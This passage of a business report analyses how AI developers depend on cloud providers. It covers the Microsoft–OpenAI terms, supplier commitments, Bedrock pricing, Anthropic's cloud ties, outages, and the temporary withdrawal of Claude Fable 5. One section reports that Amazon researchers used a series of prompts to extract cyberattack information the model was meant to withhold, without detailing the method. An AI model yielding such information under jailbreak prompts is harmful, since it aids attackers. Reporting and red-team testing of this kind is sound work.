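| Terms from | Where OpenAI can rent computing | Where OpenAI can offer its API | Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology |
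|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Azure only | Azure only | Exclusive |
| January 2025 | Elsewhere if Microsoft declines to supply new capacity | Azure only | Exclusive |
| October 2025 | Anywhere | Azure only until AGI, except for US national security customers | Exclusive until AGI, and extended to 2032 |
| April 2026 | Anywhere, with Microsoft as "primary" partner | Any cloud | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |

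The first change, which Microsoft (2025) announced in January of that year, gave the company a right of first refusal. OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the chance to supply any new capacity, and could buy elsewhere whatever Microsoft could not supply. Microsoft also let OpenAI build extra capacity, mainly for research and training. This allowed for Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX to spend an initial $100 billion on American data centres.

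The October agreement was part of a restructuring that turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose as well as ordinary shareholders. Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion (Microsoft, 2025), or about ten times what it had invested by the end of 2024. OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal.

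To remain OpenAI's exclusive supplier, Microsoft would have had to meet all of its demand for computing, and OpenAI had by then committed itself to $1.4 trillion of infrastructure, according to Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025). That is more than twice what Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet together expect to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. Axios judged it far more than Microsoft would want to pay for alone. By giving up exclusivity, Microsoft kept a very large order and let other companies take on the rest of the building and the debt.

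Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud. New products still appear first on Azure, unless Microsoft can't support what they need and chooses not to. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, but the total is now capped. Under the October terms, those payments would have continued until a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI. In return for losing exclusivity, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of what it earns from reselling OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

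### $730 billion of promises

Two months before the April change, Amazon promised to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion at the start and $35 billion once certain conditions were met, according to Amazon. OpenAI agreed to use 2 gigawatts of capacity based on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip (OpenAI, 2026). It also raised an existing $38 billion contract with AWS by $100 billion over eight years, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI and Amazon Announce $50 Billion Deal to Scale Enterprise AI*. The full $50 billion would cover only 36% of the $138 billion that OpenAI has promised to spend with Amazon.

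SoftBank and Nvidia each put $30 billion into the same funding round, according to ABI Research's *Amazon Invests in and Partners with OpenAI* (2026). Nvidia's money can return to it less directly than Amazon's, because OpenAI may spend it on renting computing from Oracle, which buys Nvidia's chips.

The German investors' article *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026) lists OpenAI's promises to suppliers as of 4 December. The last column compares each one with the supplier's total order backlog.

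| Supplier | OpenAI's promise, up to | Share of supplier's orders, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300bn | 45% |
| Microsoft | $250bn | 37% |
| Amazon | $138bn | 24% |
| CoreWeave | $22bn | 17% |
| Cerebras, a chip designer | $20bn | not given |

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, nearly 20% below its own plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the article. The contracts last between five and eight years. Spread evenly, their $730 billion total comes to $91 billion a year over eight years, or $146 billion a year over five. To pay all of it, OpenAI would have to grow a great deal or raise much more money. But many of the amounts are upper limits, and the suppliers may never receive them in full.

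Oracle has the most to lose. Its contract with OpenAI covers about five years from 2027 and would bring in an average of $60 billion a year if OpenAI uses everything. Oracle is building up to 4.5 gigawatts of data centres for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt costs $8.5 billion a year, so the full 4.5 would cost about $38 billion a year and leave Oracle a margin of 36%. If the computers last only three years, the estimate rises to $13 billion a gigawatt, or $58.5 billion a year in total, and the margin almost disappears. These estimates are for a typical American data centre, and Oracle's costs may differ.

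Oracle also has to pay for the buildings before it receives the rent. CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise* reports that Oracle announced on 20 November that the contract was fully funded. It had raised $20 billion that month, half from shares and half from debt. Part of the funding comes from its equipment suppliers. Oracle also plans to use advance payments from customers and machines that customers supply, and it does not expect its operations to generate spare cash until the second half of its 2028 financial year, according to Infobae's *Oracle asegura que tiene fondos para cumplir su contrato* (2026). The German article puts its debt, including leases, at around $167 billion, with a credit rating one step above junk.

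Microsoft is better protected. OpenAI made up 45% of its contracted future revenue in January 2026, according to StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of Microsoft's call with investors. Managers responded to worries about this by noting that the other 55% came from many industries and countries and had grown by 28% in a year. They also said that most of the contracts for AI chips cover the chips' whole useful life. Such contracts remove the risk of Microsoft owning chips nobody wants, provided the customers can keep paying.

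Investors reacted to the news about OpenAI's revenue roughly in line with these differences. On 4 December Microsoft's shares fell by 3.7%, Oracle's by 9.4%, CoreWeave's by 12.2% and Cerebras's by 17.7%. A few of today's suppliers have built their plans around one customer, whereas AWS in its early years could have lost almost any customer without harm.

### Owners and users of AI chips

Ownership of AI chips is difficult to measure because companies publish little about how many they have. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, but its share prospectus doesn't disclose the split between them or how much power they use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Companies also often use chips they don't own. Anthropic leases TPUs for five years at a time, and some of the machines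 in Oracle's data centres may belong to Oracle's customers. Counting chips by owner would therefore rank companies differently from counting them by user.

Spending on cloud services gives a rough idea of who rents out AI chips. Neoclouds had 5% of the cloud market in the first quarter of 2026, according to Computer Weekly. If AI services were already a third of the market and neoclouds sold nothing else, neoclouds had about 15% of AI cloud services. The other 85% would have gone to the hyperscalers, Oracle and other established providers, and AI companies that sell their own models as a service. These figures leave out chips that companies use for their own products, such as Google's search engine. The largest companies use many such chips, so their share of all AI chips is probably higher than their share of AI rentals.

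Companies that design chips also keep some control over them. In January 2025, FTC staff noted that Amazon, Microsoft and Google rented out the AI chips they had designed but did not sell them. Google has since begun selling its chips to other data-centre operators, but developers who adapt their software to Amazon's Trainium chips still have to rent them from AWS.

Nvidia's customers have a similar problem because its programming software, CUDA, works only with Nvidia chips. Nvidia counted four million developers using CUDA in May 2023. Cloud providers have tried to reduce this dependence with help from their partners. Anthropic works with AWS on the design of Trainium, and OpenAI tested early designs of Microsoft's Maia chip. At least one provider valued its partnership partly because the arrangement kept a major developer from training only on a competitor's chips. Anthropic uses four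 kinds of chip, which takes more engineering work but makes it less dependent on any one supplier.

### AI companies and neoclouds as cloud providers

Synergy Research Group's ranking for the third quarter of 2026 included four companies that few people would have expected to see there five years earlier. CoreWeave and Anthropic each had 2% of the market and SpaceX's AI arm had 3%, according to ChannelNews (2026). TelecomTV puts OpenAI at about 1%. SpaceX started selling cloud services only that year.

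Newcomers like these are taking share from established providers, but the three largest, AWS, Microsoft and Google, have lost little so far. Their combined quarterly sales rose by about 54% in a year, from roughly $66 billion to $102 billion, and they accounted for more than half of the market's growth. Everybody else's sales rose by about 61%, but from a smaller base. Smaller established providers, such as national telephone companies, may have lost more share because they can't offer AI computing on the same scale.

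Some of the newcomers also depend on the companies they are taking share from. Anthropic counts as a provider because other companies pay to use its models as a platform service, but it rents or leases most of the machines the models run on, including from Amazon and Google. If a customer pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays AWS $15 of that for computing, a market total that adds both companies' sales includes $115 for a service that sold for $100. AWS's market share also understates its role, since Anthropic could not provide the service without the machines.

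Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and related infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to its prospectus. Less than a third went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to research and training. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything, more than twice the company's annualized second-quarter revenue. Anthropic blacked out the total for its computing deals, so estimates vary. MarketWatch added up to $807 billion of possible spending. Reuters, working from an earlier draft, reported at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity.

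Such long commitments tie a customer to its suppliers more firmly than egress fees do. The teapot shop can leave AWS at the end of the month. Anthropic can move work between its suppliers and decline new contracts, but it will still owe most of the money under its existing contracts until they end.

Neoclouds are more independent in that they own more of what they rent out, but their customers, debts and chip supply are weak points. CoreWeave has three contracts with OpenAI worth up to $22.4 billion. OpenAI accounts for at most 17% of CoreWeave's orders, a smaller share than at Microsoft or Amazon, so CoreWeave's fall on 4 December probably had more to do with its heavy borrowing. A late payment does more harm to a provider that owes interest on its chips than to one with large profits from other businesses.

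Cerebras depends on OpenAI, its main customer, for both revenue and financing. Their contract runs to 2028 and is worth nearly 40 times Cerebras's 2025 revenue of $510 million. OpenAI has also lent Cerebras $1 billion and holds warrants, which are rights to buy Cerebras shares. If OpenAI cut its orders, Cerebras would lose revenue and still owe OpenAI money.

Nvidia supplies chips to many neoclouds and owns part of OpenAI, one of their largest customers. It can therefore gain from the growth of neoclouds whichever of them succeed, and they compete with AWS rather than with Nvidia. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects the newcomers to consolidate. If larger providers buy the failed ones or rent their buildings, the market could become more concentrated again.

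### Licences for computing rented to Chinese companies

Export controls on chips originally applied to shipments across borders, so a Chinese company that could not import an advanced AI chip could still rent one that had been legally shipped to a data centre in another country. Since 19 November 2026 a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

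A rule like this is practical because the computing comes from a limited number of large, fixed sites. An operator can't hide a gigawatt campus, which needs a major power connection and huge deliveries of chips from a few makers. The operator also has a contract with each customer and a record of what the customer uses. Renting also gives a government power over computing that is already in use, because a provider can shut off a tenant in minutes. If a company bought its chips before a ban, the government would have to find and seize them.

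Enforcement still depends on the provider knowing who is using its computers. A Chinese company could rent through a reseller or a subsidiary in a third country. It could also spread its work among several providers, each supplying too little computing to count as significant. Splitting works reasonably well for inference, because each question is a separate job. Training a large model is much harder to split, because it needs thousands of chips with fast links between them, usually at one site.

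## Amazon Bedrock and AI models rented through the cloud

Most companies that use AI send text to a model on another company's machines and pay for the text it reads and writes, rather than renting chips themselves. This is called hosted model access. It resembles renting a managed database such as DynamoDB, except that customers who leave can't take the model with them as they could take their data to another database. Amazon sells hosted models through Bedrock, which it opened to all AWS customers in September 2023. Microsoft sells them through Foundry and Google through Vertex AI.

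### From a question to a bill

Suppose the teapot shop adds an assistant to its website, and a visitor asks whether a teapot can go in the dishwasher.

1. The shop's program combines the question with its standing instructions and the teapot's description, and signs the request with the shop's AWS credentials.
2. It sends the text to Bedrock's address in one region and names the model it wants.
3. Bedrock checks that the shop's account may use that model, then passes the text to machines that already have the model in memory.
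4. Software there splits the text into tokens, and the model writes its answer one token at a time.
5. Bedrock sends back the answer with a count of the tokens, and adds the charge to the shop's AWS bill.

Suppose a model costs $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. A question with a 1,500-token request and a 200-token answer then costs $0.0045 + $0.003 = $0.0075, and ten thousand such questions a month cost $75.

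The model stores nothing between requests, so the program must resend the whole conversation each time. If every question and answer adds 500 tokens, the visitor's tenth request is about 5,000 tokens long, and all ten total 27,500. Providers usually charge less for repeated text, but an AI agent that makes hundreds of requests to finish one job can still run up a large bill.

A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets during training. The shop never receives the weights, so it can't keep using the model if the provider stops offering it.

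### Why customers buy from their own cloud provider

Each of the three stores sells the provider's own models alongside those of other developers, some of which compete with them.

| Store | Provider's own models | Some of the others on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Nova | Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Mistral's models |
| Microsoft Foundry | MAI | OpenAI's GPT models, Claude, Llama |
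| Google Vertex AI | Gemini | Claude, Llama, Mistral's models |

AWS and Google run copies of Claude on their own machines for their customers. When Microsoft began selling Claude in November 2025, Anthropic's systems ran the model, and Azure handled only sign-in and billing.

A company that already uses AWS could also buy Claude directly from Anthropic, but Bedrock is easier because its engineers already have AWS accounts and permissions, and its lawyers have already approved Amazon as a supplier. Spending commitments are a stronger reason to use Bedrock. Suppose the company has promised to spend $1 million with AWS this year but is on course to spend only $900,000. It has to pay the missing $100,000 anyway. If it buys $100,000 of Claude from Anthropic, it pays $1.1 million in all. If it buys the same amount through Bedrock, and the purchase counts towards the commitment, as it usually does,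 it pays $1 million, the same as if it had bought no Claude at all.

This helps explain why the stores have become important to Anthropic. They brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic.

The size of the fee is not public, but Anthropic's accounts give a rough upper limit. Its sales through the three providers were about $7.8 billion in those six months. Its fees to all sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, when it spent only $120 million on sales, marketing and partnerships combined. The fees were therefore at most about $2.8 billion, or 36 cents for each dollar of sales through the clouds. The providers received less than that if some of the money went to other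 partners. The fee may also cover the cost of running the model, so it may not all be profit.

### Anthropic's suppliers, shareholders and shops

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also supply Anthropic with computing power, own shares in it and sell models that compete with Claude. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and its prospectus describes these ties in unusual detail.

| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
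|---|---|---|---|
| Invested by October 2026 | about $18bn | about $23bn | not given |
| Share of Anthropic after the listing | 14.7% | 13.7% | not given |
| Least that Anthropic must spend on its cloud | $110.0bn | $121.3bn | $44.9bn |
| Store that sells Claude | Bedrock | Vertex AI | Foundry |

The spending figures come from an amended filing described in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and the stakes come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Reported totals for Amazon's investment vary. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* gives $13 billion, and the $5 billion difference may be one instalment of a later financing agreement. Microsoft, Google and Nvidia each bought an undisclosed number of shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside the listing, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX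 with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $159 billion at the listing price, nearly nine times the larger estimate of its investment. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holdings in the first quarter of 2026. The shares give Amazon no votes, and it has no seat on Anthropic's board. Any influence it has comes mainly from supplying computing and customers, much as the CMA found for Microsoft and OpenAI.

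Anthropic's contract with AWS runs until April 2036. If Anthropic spends less than $110 billion by then, it has to pay the difference, and it can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*.

Anthropic's customers have promised it much less than it has promised its suppliers. Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and in June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Its commitments for computing and infrastructure have since reached $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due within a year of 30 September. Its revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, so it has to keep growing to pay its suppliers. It has been trying to move large customers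 to multi-year contracts with minimum spending. Customers that accept get cheaper tokens but give up some of their freedom to change models.

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its cloud providers could favour their own models, put their own need for computing first, and learn things about its business that help them compete with it. Prospectuses normally list every possible risk, so this does not show that any provider has done so. But Anthropic is paying to reduce the risk. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that spreads its work across its suppliers, and a plan called Anthropic Direct. Partners will find the land and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the computing for five years at $125.2 billion before interest. Anthropic expects the plan to take a growing share of its spending on computing,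 but it will remain a large customer of the hyperscalers because it has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion between them.

### What the FTC staff found, and what has changed

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covered OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships with cloud providers as of September 2024. Besides circular spending, FTC staff found that the providers had rights to a share of the developers' revenue and, in some cases, consultation or exclusivity rights. The partners could place engineers in each other's companies. Providers could also see confidential information such as a developer's finances, its chip plans and how much its customers used its models.

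FTC staff were concerned that other AI developers might find it harder to get chips and engineers, that the partners might find it harder to change providers, and that a provider might use what it learned to build competing products. The report made no finding that anyone had broken the law. It also left out which terms belonged to which partnership, so outsiders can't check how serious the concerns are in a particular case.

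By the time of the report, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google had invested $2.55 billion. Google's total is now about nine times as large. Anthropic's minimum spending commitment has grown to more than 27 times the reported amount for Amazon and more than 40 times for Google, which makes the concern about changing providers more serious. Exclusivity has become less of a problem, because OpenAI can now sell its models on any cloud and Anthropic has added Microsoft and SpaceX as suppliers. The minimums Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft make up about 31% of its total commitments.

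The FTC's own interest is harder to judge. Andrew Ferguson, who had partly dissented from the report, became the agency's chairman days after its publication. Seven months later, *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, described the report's significance as uncertain.

### Outages of Claude and Gemini

On 24 August 2026, requests to four Claude models began to fail at 5:06 a.m. UTC. The Free Press Journal's *Claude Was Down For Thousands, Including Users In India* reports that Anthropic found the cause within about 20 minutes but did not fix the problem until 8:30. The outage affected the chatbot, the programming tool Claude Code and the API. Outlook Business' *Claude Down! Users Report Outage Across Chat, Code And API* quotes a user warning that people who had left agents working overnight would find the work unfinished in the morning.

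The cause of that failure is not public. Anthropic has blamed some earlier failures on demand for computing that exceeded its supply, a problem to which hosted models are particularly prone. A web server can handle a few extra visitors by responding more slowly, but each answer from a large model occupies scarce, expensive chips, so providers keep few of them idle.

The failure on 23 November was shorter but affected more models. The tracking site IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) lists its duration as 1 hour 18 minutes. Anthropic deployed a fix after 18 minutes, and service appeared normal an hour later. The errors affected all of Anthropic's current models and some others, so customers could not avoid them by switching to another Claude model. Customers of Bedrock or Vertex AI may have fared better, because those platforms run separate copies of the models,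 but the record covers only Anthropic's own services and doesn't show whether they did.

*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists both the August failures and an outage of Google's Gemini. In one Gemini failure, users in Britain and the United States got error codes when they started a new request, and some complained that Google's status information showed no problem (Hindustan Times, *Is Google Gemini down?*).

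Some customers use a gateway, a service that passes requests to models from many developers and can switch between them when one fails, but the gateway can also fail. Cloudflare's *AI Gateway* (2026) reports that on 26 November the company began investigating errors in requests its gateway sent to Gemini 4 models through Vertex AI. The notice covered only customers who paid for Gemini through Cloudflare's combined bill.

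### The 19 days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 and had to withdraw it three days later. Nolan (2026) reports in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s* that Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that the model was supposed to withhold, and that Andy Jassy raised this with senior American officials. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from providing Fable 5, and the more restricted Mythos 5, to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees.

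Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. A person familiar with the company said it had 90 minutes to do so and no earlier warning of a national security threat. White House officials told Politico they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them first. Dario Amodei had argued that the method Amazon found was narrow.

Amazon invested in Anthropic, rented servers to it, sold its models through Bedrock and competed with it. Amazon also helped to start the process that took Anthropic's newest model off the market. It isn't clear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model. As a shareholder and seller of Claude, Amazon stood to lose from the withdrawal, so rivalry is a weak explanation for its warning. Still, few firms that rent out servers can examine a customer's main product so closely.

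The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day (The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026)). The 19-day interruption lasted more than 130 times as long as the August outage. *Fable's Return and Fallout* mentions only platforms that Anthropic controls, so customers of the cloud stores may have waited longer.

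Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8 (Fortune, 2026). These were enough for an assistant that answers simple product questions, but less useful to security firms that wanted Fable 5 for its new abilities. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes those firms' frustration. Buying Fable 5 from another cloud would not have helped, because the order applied to the model itself. A rival's newest model might not have been available either. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

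The damage was probably modest, since few customers could have built much around a model in three days. If the order had come after six months, many more would have had to rebuild their products. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had already been using the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to review how deeply they had built AI models into their systems and how the companies would keep working without them.

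### Models that anyone can download

The consultancy Futurum Group argued in *The US Just Switched Off Anthropic’s Frontier Model* that the episode strengthened the case for open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the weights, so anyone can download and run them. A government can stop a developer from releasing the next version, but it can't easily recall copies that people already have.

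The best open-weight models, mostly from Chinese companies, are some months behind the best closed ones. The newest version of Claude Opus was 4.8 in June and 5.5 by late November, so a user six months behind misses several releases. The teapot shop would hardly notice the delay, but a firm that competes on the quality of its programming agents would.

Running a large model also takes expensive machines. A model with 700 billion weights needs 700 gigabytes of memory at one byte per weight. If an AI chip has 141 gigabytes, five chips barely hold the model, and a standard server with eight has memory left over for processing requests. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the server costs $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year. The shop's assistant costs $900 a year at the earlier prices, so renting the whole server would be cheaper only above about 77,000 questions a day. Hosted open-weight models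 usually cost less per token than closed ones, which raises the break-even point.

Most users of the largest open-weight models therefore have good reason to rent them by the token, and Bedrock, Foundry and Vertex AI all offer some of these models that way. No reliable public count exists of how many users rent them on hyperscalers' machines. Those who do depend on the same regions and control planes as the hyperscaler's other customers, but they can move more easily, because another provider can run the identical model and storing a spare copy of the 700-gigabyte model costs only $17.50 a month at the price assumed earlier.

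| Problem | Same lab's older model | Same model from another store | Another lab's closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own service fails | Sometimes helps | Usually helps | Helps | Helps |
| A government withdraws the model | Helps, but is weaker | Does not help | Helps, unless restricted too | Helps |
| The cloud region fails | Helps only if it runs elsewhere | Helps if it runs elsewhere | Helps if it runs elsewhere | Helps if it runs elsewhere |

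Any of these backups can run short of chips if thousands of other customers switch to it at once, as happened with ordinary servers in London.

### Renting a model compared with renting a server

Moving data is hardly an obstacle for a customer who rents a model. The shop's 120,000 questions and answers a year come to less than a gigabyte of text, which costs a few cents to send out of AWS. The contracts are also easier to leave, unless the customer has committed to a minimum spend.

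A program built around DynamoDB may take months to rewrite, while one that only sends text to a model and reads the reply may take a few days. But engineers can't simply check that the old and new systems give identical results, because two models will word their answers differently and make different mistakes. If the shop keeps 500 real questions as a test, putting them to a new model costs $3.75, but reading the answers at two minutes each takes almost 17 hours. Customers who stay also have to do some of this work, because developers retire old models and the replacements behave differently.

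| | Server | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to move | Often a lot | Very little | Very little, plus the weights |
| Changes to the program | Days to months | Often days | Often days |
| Checking after a move | Compare the results | Judge new answers | Brief, if the model is the same |
| Other sellers | Many | The developer and its partners | Many |
| Running it on-premises | Possible | Rarely possible | Possible, but expensive |

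The last row shows the largest difference. 37signals could buy Dell servers and leave AWS, but it could not have bought a copy of Claude to run on them. A customer who pays to train a closed model further on its own examples normally can't take the adapted version away either.

Moving also becomes harder as customers use more of a store's other tools. Bedrock has tools that search a company's documents for information a model needs, limit what the model may discuss and run agents that act through the company's AWS permissions. If the teapot shop's assistant uses these tools to look up orders and issue refunds, the shop may still be able to change models quickly within Bedrock, but moving to Vertex AI means rebuilding the searches, limits and permissions.
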